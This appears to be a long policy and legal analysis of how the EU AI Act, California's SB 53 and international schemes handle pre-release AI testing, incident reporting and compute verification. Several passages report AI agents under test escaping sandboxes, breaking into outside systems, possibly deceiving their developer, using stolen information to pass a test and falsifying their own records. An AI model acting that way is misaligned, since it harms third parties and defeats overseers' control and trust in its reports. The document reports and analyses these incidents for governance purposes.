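A developer usually has a working model for weeks or months before its customers do. According to Pistillo's *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2026), a legal commentary, OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. The commentary also cites METR's estimate from early 2026 that the best models inside companies were about two months ahead of the best public ones. The deployment hook does not apply during this period because nobody outside the company can buy or download the model yet. The output hook may apply if the model's results or harmful effects reach the country, but the damage may already have happened by then.

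A thief who copies the weights before release can run the model, and later rules about sales will not recover the copy. An employee might use the model for an attack while facing fewer safeguards than a customer would. The model can also harm outsiders during a test, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents did in 2026. Portugal has a strong claim once an agent has copied a Portuguese supplier's database, but it has little say beforehand over how an American company isolates its tests.

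AI companies are also starting to use internal deployment, meaning the use of their own models inside the company, to build their next models. OpenAI aimed to build an automated research intern by September 2026, and said that month that it had succeeded. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that such work could widen the gap between internal and public models. Governments would then know less about the most capable systems.

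### How the AI Act could cover internal use

The EU AI Act does not clearly say whether it covers internal deployment. Suppose the American company in the hiring case has built a more capable successor to its model. For four months before the launch, its engineers in Texas and a small team in Dublin use the new model as a coding agent. Pistillo's commentary offers several ways to bring the agent under the Act.

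The most direct argument that the EU AI Act applies relies on "putting into service" in Article 2(1)(a). The Act defines this as supplying an AI system for first use to a deployer or "for own use in the Union". The definition fits well because the company has given the agent to its own staff in Dublin. The Act does not define "supply", but other EU product laws treat it as making a product available, and the AI Act does not require payment. The argument is weaker if only the engineers in Texas use the agent, because use in the Union is then hard to find.

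Article 2(1)(a) also covers providers that place a system on the market, which must happen in the course of a commercial activity. Pistillo points out that the EU's deforestation law counts a trader's use of goods in its own business as commercial activity. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also give a model used for internal processes as an example of market placement. But most people would not describe giving a tool to one's own employees as putting it on the market. As Pistillo acknowledges, counting internal use as market placement would also remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

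Article 2(1)(b) of the EU AI Act covers deployers established or located in the EU, and a company can be the deployer of a system it built itself. The Act can therefore apply to a company that uses its own model before releasing it. But this does little to address pre-release risks such as the theft of model weights or a model escaping its test environment, because deployers' duties mainly concern transparency and high-risk uses such as hiring.

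The output clause, Article 2(1)(c), could apply even if the agent never ran in the EU. In Pistillo's example, a foreign developer uses an internal system abroad to speed up AI research and sends the findings to its staff in the EU, who use them. Those findings are plausibly an output used in the EU. However, the clause covers systems, not general-purpose models, and the company could avoid it by keeping its EU staff off the project.

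### Recital 97 and general-purpose models

The duties that matter most before a release, such as assessing systemic risk and reporting serious incidents, fall on providers of general-purpose models. For models, Article 2(1)(a) mentions only placing on the market, not putting into service. Pistillo's preferred answer relies on recital 97 and has four steps:

1. A model needs tools, computing power and access to the company's code to be useful internally, so developers build it into an AI system.
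2. When the company gives that system to its staff in the EU, it puts the system into service there.
3. Under recital 97, a model that a provider has built into its own system and put into service "should be considered to be placed on the market".
4. The provider must then meet the duties for models as well as those for systems.

This argument is more convincing than stretching the ordinary meaning of "market", but it depends on a recital. Quintais's objection to recital 106, that a recital cannot create a duty that the articles lack, applies here too. Supporters can reply that recital 97 only explains a term that Article 2 already uses. Another difficulty is that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

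Under Recital 97, however, the duties do not apply if a company uses its own model purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that summarises staff meetings would probably be exempt, but the coding agent might not be if the company relied on it to write the software it sells.

Pistillo also argues from the Act's purpose that if it covered internal AI systems but not those containing general-purpose models, it would regulate the weaker systems and exempt the most dangerous. This is a good reason for legislators to cover internal models, but weaker evidence that they have. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act.

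### The exclusions for research and testing

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts AI developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". This will rarely help a commercial developer, because "sole" excludes a model that the company also uses for other work or intends to sell. Under recital 25, other AI systems remain subject to the Act even if researchers use them.

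The Act does not define scientific research, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals law. REACH treats work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year as scientific research, and work such as scaling up production in a pilot plant as product research. In AI, deliberately training a model to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour would be scientific research, while getting more computation out of each chip would be product research.

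Size and purpose do not reliably separate scientific research from product development. The Large Hadron Collider is an enormous scientific project, and a basic discovery about how models learn may end up in a product the following year. Pistillo therefore offers the comparison with REACH only as a starting point.

Article 2(8) gives developers a better defence. It excludes research, testing and development done before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service. Pistillo reads this to mean that the Act begins to apply at first deployment, whether inside or outside the company. On that reading, the American company could test its coding agent without meeting the Act's requirements until it gave the agent to the Dublin team. Pistillo leaves open whether the exclusion covers every earlier stage, from planning to the last round of training.

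His reading holds only if internal use counts as putting a system into service. A company can instead describe everything before the public launch as testing or development, and the text does not clearly rule that out.

The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data about a system. It is unclear whether the agent's attack on Hugging Face fits that definition, because OpenAI had planned an isolated test and the isolation failed.

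### Did the Act cover the summer's break-ins?

*The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from the German think tank cep, reads Article 2(8) literally and treats the test as excluded because the model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. But more than one model took part: KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model. Article 2(8) stops applying to a model once it is on the market, so it does not exclude any model in the test that OpenAI was already offering in Europe.

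For the pre-release model, the answer could depend on whether OpenAI's European staff had already been using it for other work. If they had, Pistillo's argument from recital 97 would apply. Article 2(6) is unlikely to matter, because OpenAI develops its leading models to sell them.

The European Commission told MLex that internal use of a model, including the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. This goes further than Pistillo, who thinks testing before any internal deployment is outside the Act. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that a case-by-case approach is "not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Commission to explain how it reads the exclusion, and thinks the Act would need updating if the exclusion covered agents that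 escape from a test.

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, argues that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. That aim is sensible, because damage to other people's systems is just as harmful when the agent's developer has not launched it, but it is harder to find in the Act's wording. Apart from the rule on real-world testing, whether Article 2(8) applies depends on the model's stage of development, not on where the agent ends up.

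The output clause does not resolve the problem either. The messages that OpenAI's agents left on a German website were on a server in the EU, but they were meant for other agents, which may have been running outside the EU.

The AI Office is investigating, among other questions, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, although lawyers dispute whether it can look into testing at all (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). By early December the Commission had not announced a finding against either company, so the legal question remained undecided.

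### What companies must report to the EU

If the EU AI Act applies, Article 55 requires a company whose model poses systemic risk to tell the AI Office about any serious incident "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The law firm adds that the Commission has published a template for these reports and does not treat filing one as an admission of wrongdoing.

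The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, doubt that the Hugging Face break-in caused any of these. The Commission's non-binding guidelines add cybersecurity breaches. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, also includes serious cybersecurity breaches and calls for a first report within five days.

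OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. A less destructive incident might fall outside the Act's definition, because an agent can escape its developer's control without causing any of the harms listed there.

Outside researchers said in September that agents OpenAI was testing had attacked RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, in May, two months before the Hugging Face break-in (Reuters, *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*, 2026). They said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts.

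A Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report on RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September. The AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with the company. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly and reporting only its most serious incident. That interpretation is defensible if OpenAI's account of the agents' behaviour is right. But OpenAI decided for itself whether the incident had to be reported, and the Office learned of the dispute only because outsiders had investigated.

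Reports conflict on whether OpenAI notified the EU about the hijacked German wiki. Euractiv wrote that it had not, while The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* relays a Commission statement that it had. The Commission's spokesman would not give the date, so it is unclear whether OpenAI reported the incident promptly or only after the press had covered it.

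Other disclosures in 2026 also depended heavily on the companies' own choices. Fischer and Presta describe the Australian and Google cases below, and Hoefer (2026) describes the visa forms in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

| Incident | How the authorities or the public found out |
|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent breaches Australia's Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI emails a general public inbox a month after discovering the breach |
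| Google's Gemini breaks into three companies during an outside laboratory's test | Google tells the public almost two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asks for comment |
| An Anthropic model under test files 20 incomplete visa applications on a real US government website | Anthropic reports it to the government itself |

Data protection law fills part of the gap. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026) explains that British and EU rules on personal data breaches apply even without a human attacker. But the organisation responsible for the data must notify the regulator, and that organisation is usually the victim, which may not know whose agent broke in. According to Fischer and Presta, most of the reported attacks did not expose personal data.

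### Why California's law did not require a report

California's SB 53 deals with internal use much more clearly than the AI Act does. It requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and to send the state regular summaries of those assessments. A developer cannot avoid these duties by delaying a launch. The separate duty to report individual incidents is much narrower, and covers only four kinds of "critical safety incident":

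- theft of a model's weights, or other unauthorised access to them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

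Nobody was killed or injured in the Hugging Face break-in, so only deception could have triggered a report. Arnold and Llerena think the agents may have deceived OpenAI, since they got around its restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen information. But the agents may instead have used every available method without trying to hide it. The hardest condition to meet is the increase in catastrophic risk, because the break-in did limited financial damage and came nowhere near causing mass injury.

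The deception rule does not apply to an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour in question. KQED goes too far in concluding that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skills in a controlled environment, not to see whether its models would attack a real company. So the exclusion probably did not apply, but the other conditions still made it doubtful that a report was required. California officials said the incident fell below the reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

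Under the same definition, if a spy copied the weights of the American company's unreleased model, SB 53 would not require an incident report until the theft had led to death or injury. By then the state would have lost its chance to warn likely targets.

New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois, SB 315, will shorten the deadline for reporting incidents but keep the same definition of an incident. A 72-hour deadline would have made no difference in OpenAI's case, because the law did not require OpenAI to report the incident.

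| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must be reported | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents, defined as in California |
| Deadline | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Does it cover unreleased models? | Disputed | Yes | Yes, with a link to New York |
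| In force | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that these laws require companies to establish too much before they report. A developer may not know whether a model deceived it, or what the deception implies about future risks, until someone has investigated. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report unexpected behaviour, dangerous capabilities and security failures even when nobody has been hurt. To limit the burden, a company could send a brief notice first and a full account after containing the problem.

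More reporting could also discourage companies from looking for problems, since a company that tests its models less will find fewer incidents to report. Arnold and Llerena would counter this by setting minimum standards for risk assessments and letting companies combine and anonymise some reports.

Even compulsory incident reports may contain little information. The state laws require only slightly more than a date and a short summary, and LaRoche (2026) notes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that they do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence a company must keep. GovAI finds a similar weakness in the EU, where an incident report does not trigger a compulsory independent investigation. These gaps matter when agents can falsify their own records, as some of OpenAI's did.

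### Who can act before release

The developer's home country has the strongest position, because it can give orders to the company itself whether or not anyone has bought the model. The United States government used this power in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to restrict access to its models. It also asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI agreed, according to Lawfare. Britain is in a similar position with Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

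American policy on incidents during testing still relies heavily on companies' cooperation. Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires companies to report escapes. Hoefer reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and that it put a defence official in charge of designing a process. Federal agencies then published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. A future administration could easily drop the process.

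States that host the chips, such as Texas or Norway, can also act early, for example by requiring a data centre to isolate dangerous tests from the internet. But inspectors who check the building and network won't necessarily know what a model is doing, so the state would also need information from the developer.

Other countries have less direct options. The EU can make sound testing a condition of selling a model later. Pistillo notes that the duties for models with systemic risk cover the model's whole life, including development before release. If the American company wants European customers, the AI Office can ask how it secured the weights and what happened during tests. This gives the company a reason to be careful before release, but not with a model it never intends to sell in Europe.

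According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside leading AI companies. The teams could see problems before a launch, but the EU would need consent from the company, and probably from its home government, to put them in an American office. Martino Lena supports access but thinks it is not enough while companies decide for themselves what "safe" means and when to stop testing. She proposes a public classification of these decisions, so that regulators can compare them without requiring every company to make the same choices.

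After an accident, a country can still apply its hacking laws or let victims sue. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for EU liability rules that would settle who is responsible for harm during testing. The EU's new product liability law is a poor substitute for such rules, because a model that has never left its developer may not count as a product on the market.

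Most countries will need the home state to share what it knows if they are to get earlier warning. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under suitable agreements. Arnold and Llerena recommend using this provision, but note that some American state laws restrict what officials may share from companies' assessments of internal use. Those assessments may contain the first signs that an unreleased model is dangerous.

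## International coordination on frontier risks

A country with no AI industry can still be harmed through the use of a foreign model. Suppose a criminal in Brazil uses a model hosted in Norway to shut down a hospital network in Kenya. Kenya can claim authority over the attack because the harm happened there, but it could not have required tests or safeguards beforehand if the developer never did business in the country. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives another example, in which someone uses AI to design a biological or chemical agent and releases it far away. Policymakers call such dangers to public safety "frontier risks" when they come from the most capable general-purpose models.

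### Why countries do too little alone

A developer's home country bears most of the cost of strict rules but gets only part of the benefit. Suppose safety measures would cost that country $1 billion and prevent an expected $5 billion of damage worldwide, including $500 million at home. The world would gain a net $4 billion, but the home country would lose $500 million by acting alone. Other countries could offer it something in return for requiring the measures, though they would want to check that the developer had carried them out.

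*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) warns of a regulatory "race to the bottom", in which countries loosen their rules to attract or keep developers. There is little evidence so far that developers have moved for this reason, but a country with stricter rules can fall behind even if none do. If American developers paused for tests and Chinese developers didn't, the Chinese models would catch up, and each government can cite that possibility as a reason to wait for the other to act first.

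How many countries have to agree depends on the hook.

| Hook | Who must agree | What could still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | The few countries that host the largest data centres or make advanced chips and chipmaking machines | Undeclared chips, or methods that need less computation |
| Deployment | Enough large markets that developers can't afford to avoid them | A developer that keeps its model in-house or publishes the weights |
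| Output, for business uses such as hiring | The customer's country, plus the provider's home country if a regulator has to collect money there | A provider with no assets or clients within reach |
| Output, for attacks and escaped agents | Nearly every country | One country that shelters attackers or won't share evidence |

Regulating AI by where it is trained requires the fewest countries to cooperate, but they must include the United States and China, which have most of the data-centre capacity. The Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea also matter because of their place in the chip supply chain. Regulating AI by where it is offered requires more countries, but no single one is essential. The EU, Britain, Japan and Canada could jointly set conditions that an American developer would accept to earn revenue in their markets, even if the US government stayed out.

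### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose using access to trade to spread common rules. States would create an International AI Organization (IAIO), and the scheme would work in six steps:

1. Members agree on minimum standards for civilian AI, which leaves out systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law and gives a regulator the job of enforcing them.
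3. The IAIO examines the law and the regulator's ability to enforce it, and decides whether to certify the country.
4. Members ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified countries.
5. Members can also refuse to export advanced chips and other AI inputs to those countries.
6. In the strictest version, a country has to adopt these trade restrictions before the IAIO will certify it.

As an example of a standard, Trager and colleagues suggest requiring licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. The two thresholds are consistent, since 1,000 such chips would need about a month to perform 10²⁴ operations. But they date from 2023, and DeepSeek's V3 would need a licence even though it is well below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The proposal allows the training threshold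 to change as algorithms improve.

Sanctions are often weak because each country would like the others to bear the cost of cutting off trade. The sixth step addresses this problem. A member that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk its own certification, so members could avoid enforcing the rules only by acting together. However, if one or two large markets left, others could follow.

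Membership also becomes more attractive as the group grows. Suppose a country earns $100 million a year from AI exports, and meeting the standards would cost $30 million a year. If members buy 20 per cent of those exports, staying out saves the country $30 million but loses it $20 million in sales. Once members buy more than 30 per cent, joining is cheaper. Recruiting members is therefore hardest at the start, when they have the least trade to offer each other.

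Such a ban could hurt the countries that join it. In the hiring case, if Germany, Norway, Singapore and Spain joined and the United States did not, the Berlin employer could no longer buy the Singapore firm's ranking, because the model behind it came from Texas. The Singapore firm would need a model from a certified country, and that model might be worse. If the United States and China both stayed out, members would lose access to most of the best models. Members could start with a narrower ban, such as one on the most dangerous uses, but that would put less pressure on the countries outside.

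Trager and colleagues also worry that inspections could spread technical secrets. They would have national regulators examine leading developers and let smaller countries ask the IAIO to monitor companies for them. They suggest reserving board seats for countries with advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, does for advanced nuclear states. These concessions might persuade the United States to join. But Kenya would have to trust an American regulator's account of an American company, with only the IAIO's audit of that regulator as a check.

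### Lessons from aviation and the ozone layer

Aviation has used a similar system for decades. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits whether each country can enforce them. The auditors look at the country's laws, inspectors and licensing, and leave inspecting individual airlines to the national authority. ICAO can't ground an airline, but its members can act on poor oversight. The US Federal Aviation Administration independently assesses other countries against ICAO's standards. It downgraded Mexico in May 2021, and Mexican airlines couldn't add routes to the United States until Mexico regained its rating in September 2023. China accepts foreign crew licences only if the country that issued them meets ICAO's minimum standards.

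Audits can also lead to help. After ICAO audited the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there. A country with a small AI regulator might value such assistance more than it feared the loss of trade.

The comparison between aviation and AI is weakest at the border. Officials can refuse entry to an airliner because it has a registration number and a known operator and has to land somewhere, but model weights can cross a border unnoticed. Aviation regulators can also draw on decades of accident investigations, while AI developers and governments still disagree about how to test whether a model will deceive them.

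The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, comes closer to the IAIO's trade restrictions. Members had to stop importing the main controlled chemicals from non-members in 1990 and later to stop exporting to them. They also restricted imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member could keep trading if it showed it met the treaty's limits. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and a fund helped them pay for the change. Every UN member state has since joined.

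The treaty's members also considered restricting goods that were made with the chemicals but no longer contained them, such as electronics cleaned with solvents, but decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. The IAIO's import ban would face the same problem on a much larger scale. A customs officer can test a refrigerator for a banned gas, but a ranked list of applicants or a car designed with AI contains nothing that shows which model helped make it. The ban would probably have to rely on importers' records and fines for false declarations.

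The ozone treaty had two further advantages. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for the chemicals they gave up, whereas a country that rejects the best AI models may have no equally good replacement. The United States, then a leading producer of those chemicals, also pushed for the treaty.

Trager and colleagues support trade-linked enforcement by citing a 2022 review of international treaties by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most of the treaties it examined had failed to produce their intended effects. The clearest exceptions were treaties about trade and finance, so the review gives weaker support to a safety treaty that uses trade restrictions only for enforcement. However, it also found that enforcement provisions might make other kinds of treaty more effective.

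### What a compute agreement would check

An agreement about computing power would need fewer members and could use physical evidence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency to monitor national rules on frontier AI. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified its rules. Belfield argues that AI chips are in one respect easier to control than nuclear equipment. One to three companies dominate many steps of the chip supply chain, while each item on the international list of sensitive nuclear goods has six to 59 manufacturers.

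Combining Belfield's proposals for national rules and for chips, members might have to declare:

- planned training runs above an agreed size, with an assessment of their risks;
- the identity number, owner and location of each advanced chip;
- large data centres, and large jobs that foreign customers run in them;
- the measures that protect model weights from theft;
- the results of safety tests.

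Inspectors could compare the chip register with manufacturers' sales records and then visit data centres to examine a random sample. If a country had secretly moved 1 per cent of its registered chips, the chance that a sample of *n* chips would include at least one missing chip is approximately:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If 1 per cent of a country's registered chips have been diverted, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that is missing, whether the country has registered 100,000 chips or a million. In a stock of 100,000, 1 per cent is 1,000 chips, and Trager and colleagues would require a licence for a data centre of that size. A fairly small team of inspectors could therefore detect a diversion large enough to matter.

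Belfield also describes a remote check in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't respond in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use without seeing the data or code, which would make the check easier for companies to accept.

Neither method detects chips that were never registered. A Chinese register could omit many smuggled chips from the start unless Beijing admitted having them. Inspectors would also need production records from Huawei and its suppliers, which China treats as strategically sensitive.

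Ansari's April 2026 study of hardware controls rated how close such checks were to practical use.

| Check | What it could show | State of the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | How much computing a customer has used | Usable now, if the companies cooperate |
| Electricity use and heat | That a large data centre is operating | Usable now, but can't identify AI training alone |
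| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is renting the chips | Possible soon, though companies would need to share information |
| Counters inside chips | How many operations a chip has performed | Needs more research and development |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Whether a training run matched its declaration | Among the least developed |

The checks that a treaty between rivals would need most are the least ready. Nvidia's H100 chips already count their operations, but engineers designed the counters to find faults, and whoever controls the chip's software can access them. One proposed design would spread 10,000 small security circuits across each chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together, they would take up less than 0.5 per cent of the transistors on a chip with 80 billion. Fitting the circuits on the chip is therefore easier than building them so that a government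 with full access to the chip can't secretly disable them.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop such hardware, and that the hardware would need another four years to spread widely enough. If the companies started at the end of 2026, the earliest a treaty could rely on it would be sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then China may make many more of its own chips, which would make an agreement among today's few suppliers less effective.

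Ansari argues that the hardware only has to show evidence of tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, rather than be impossible to break. This is a sensible standard for a large training run, which takes weeks or months and gives other countries time to respond, though they would still have to agree in advance on what to do about tampering. The standard is a poor one for a finished model, because a government could copy the weights and use them before anyone reacted.

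### Shared tests and incident reports

Countries that can't agree on a treaty could still accept each other's tests. The EU and the United States do this for medicines. Each assessed the other's inspectors and now generally relies on their reports about drug factories, although it can still send its own. Germany could similarly accept a British laboratory's finding about an AI model's hacking ability and decide for itself whether the risk was too high. Ansari notes in *Beyond Training* that international agreements can set up shared certification authorities and mutual recognition that no country could create alone.

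Article 39 of the EU AI Act provides a limited basis for this. It allows testing bodies from outside the EU to assess high-risk systems if their country has an agreement with the Union. That would help a firm like the one in Singapore more than the developer of a frontier model, because frontier models come under separate rules.

Differences between national laws make it harder for one country to recognise another's whole set of rules than to recognise a single test. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that these governments regulate similar subjects but disagree about almost everything else, including which models to cover. Of the 17 jurisdictions that define the models they regulate, 15 use a written description or the type of content a model produces. The other two, the EU and South Korea, use a property of the model itself and add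 a numerical threshold. A model that needs a safety assessment in the EU may not fall under any equivalent rule elsewhere, so there may be no foreign assessment for the EU to recognise.

Test results also go out of date, because a developer can change a model's safeguards or give it new tools a week after the laboratory has finished. A useful agreement would have to specify which version the laboratory tested, how much access it had and which changes require a new test.

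Shared incident reporting requires even less of governments. Only five months after the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, countries adopted a convention that requires early notice of nuclear accidents likely to affect other states but doesn't regulate how countries run their reactors. A similar rule for AI could require a government that learned of an escaped agent to warn any country whose systems the agent had reached. With such a rule, the German website moderator who deleted agents' messages in June 2026 might have learned much sooner where the messages came from.

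Such a system depends on what governments know, and many incidents in 2026 became known only because a company or an outside researcher chose to disclose them. Countries would need compatible domestic reporting requirements before they had much to share. They would also need confidential channels, since criminals could learn of an unfixed weakness from an early report.

### Diplomacy in late 2026

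The autumn's initiatives drew many signatures but created no binding duties. At the UN General Assembly's annual meeting of leaders in September, 135 of them raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

On 21 September, Norway and Finland published a joint appeal with leaders from 18 other countries and the president of the European Commission. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the signatories ask companies to adopt mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. This is more cautious than proposing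 a monitoring body. The signatories do not say who would run the institution, what it could inspect or how it would deal with a country that refused.

Germany, Norway, Singapore and Spain, four of the five countries in the hiring case, were among the first to sign the appeal, but the United States, where the model was trained, was not. Four days later, Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) reported that 26 countries supported it, still not including the United States or China.

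Both governments and companies signed the Paris Call of 9 November. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* lists six countries and ten companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies. The call was open to new signatories, which may explain some of the difference. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are on both lists, and Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments are on neither.

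The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public collection of non-sensitive test results in a standard format. Developers also committed to mechanisms to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use, which the EU AI Act may not clearly cover. Other promises are weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories will explore whether a cooperation mechanism for serious incidents would help. The French safety group CeSIA thinks the call is too weak, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. The call does have little legal force, but standard test reports would be a practical first step towards mutual recognition.

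At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He suggested that they start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). The next day he asked the Security Council for common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

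A year might be enough to agree on test formats and incident reports, but not to develop the hardware for a compute treaty. Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)), so his successor will have to keep governments to the timetable.

Participants in Barbados proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries basic computing power. Like the Montreal Protocol's fund, the pools could give those countries a reason to accept common rules. Without such a benefit, a country with no AI industry might see certification mainly as a barrier to buying AI.

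Other governments plan to continue the work in 2027. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). Norway will make frontier AI safety its priority when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

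The United States prefers arrangements with its own companies. In September, President Trump brought together leading executives, who signed an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). A year earlier, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. That position would rule out a strong IAIO but might leave room for technical cooperation on tests.

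China was absent from the September appeal, but it has generally supported a role for the UN, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with its headquarters in Shanghai. The proposal emphasizes sharing the technology and helping developing countries more than inspecting frontier developers. The United States is unlikely to give a body based in Shanghai access to American laboratories, and China has the same reason to distrust one led by the United States and its allies.

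In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was easy to agree on because neither government had to reveal anything about its technology, but for the same reason it cannot be verified.

### Pressure or provocation

Some advocates of broad national rules expect them to lead to international ones. A developer that faces conflicting duties in Brussels, Seoul and Sacramento may prefer a single standard and ask its own government to negotiate one. There is a precedent in shipping. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, the United States decided in 1990 to require double hulls on oil tankers, including foreign ones, that used its ports. Two years later, the International Maritime Organization adopted a similar standard for much of the world's tanker fleet.

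Critics can point to the EU's attempt to charge airlines for carbon emissions. From 2012, the scheme covered flights between Europe and other continents and counted emissions from the whole journey. China told its airlines not to take part, and the US Congress passed a law allowing the government to keep American airlines out. The EU suspended the charge for intercontinental flights before the end of the year. In 2016, members of the International Civil Aviation Organization agreed on a global scheme, but it required airlines only to offset growth in emissions above a baseline. European pressure probably sped up that agreement, but the resulting rule was much weaker than the EU had wanted.

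The American tanker rule concerned the safety of ships that entered American waters, while the EU's aviation charge applied to emissions over other countries and the open sea. The United States was also harder to retaliate against than the EU. An AI rule that requires safety tests before a model goes on sale in Europe resembles the tanker rule. One that covers every foreign company whose output might reach Europe is closer to the aviation charge, and the American government has already threatened tariffs over narrower European rules.

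When a state's rules reach companies abroad, an international scheme can also become less attractive. Trager and colleagues consider letting a leading state monitor companies in other countries as a condition of trade, but expect this to be controversial. They warn that it could undermine the IAIO, because a country gains less from certification if its companies still have to satisfy a foreign inspector.

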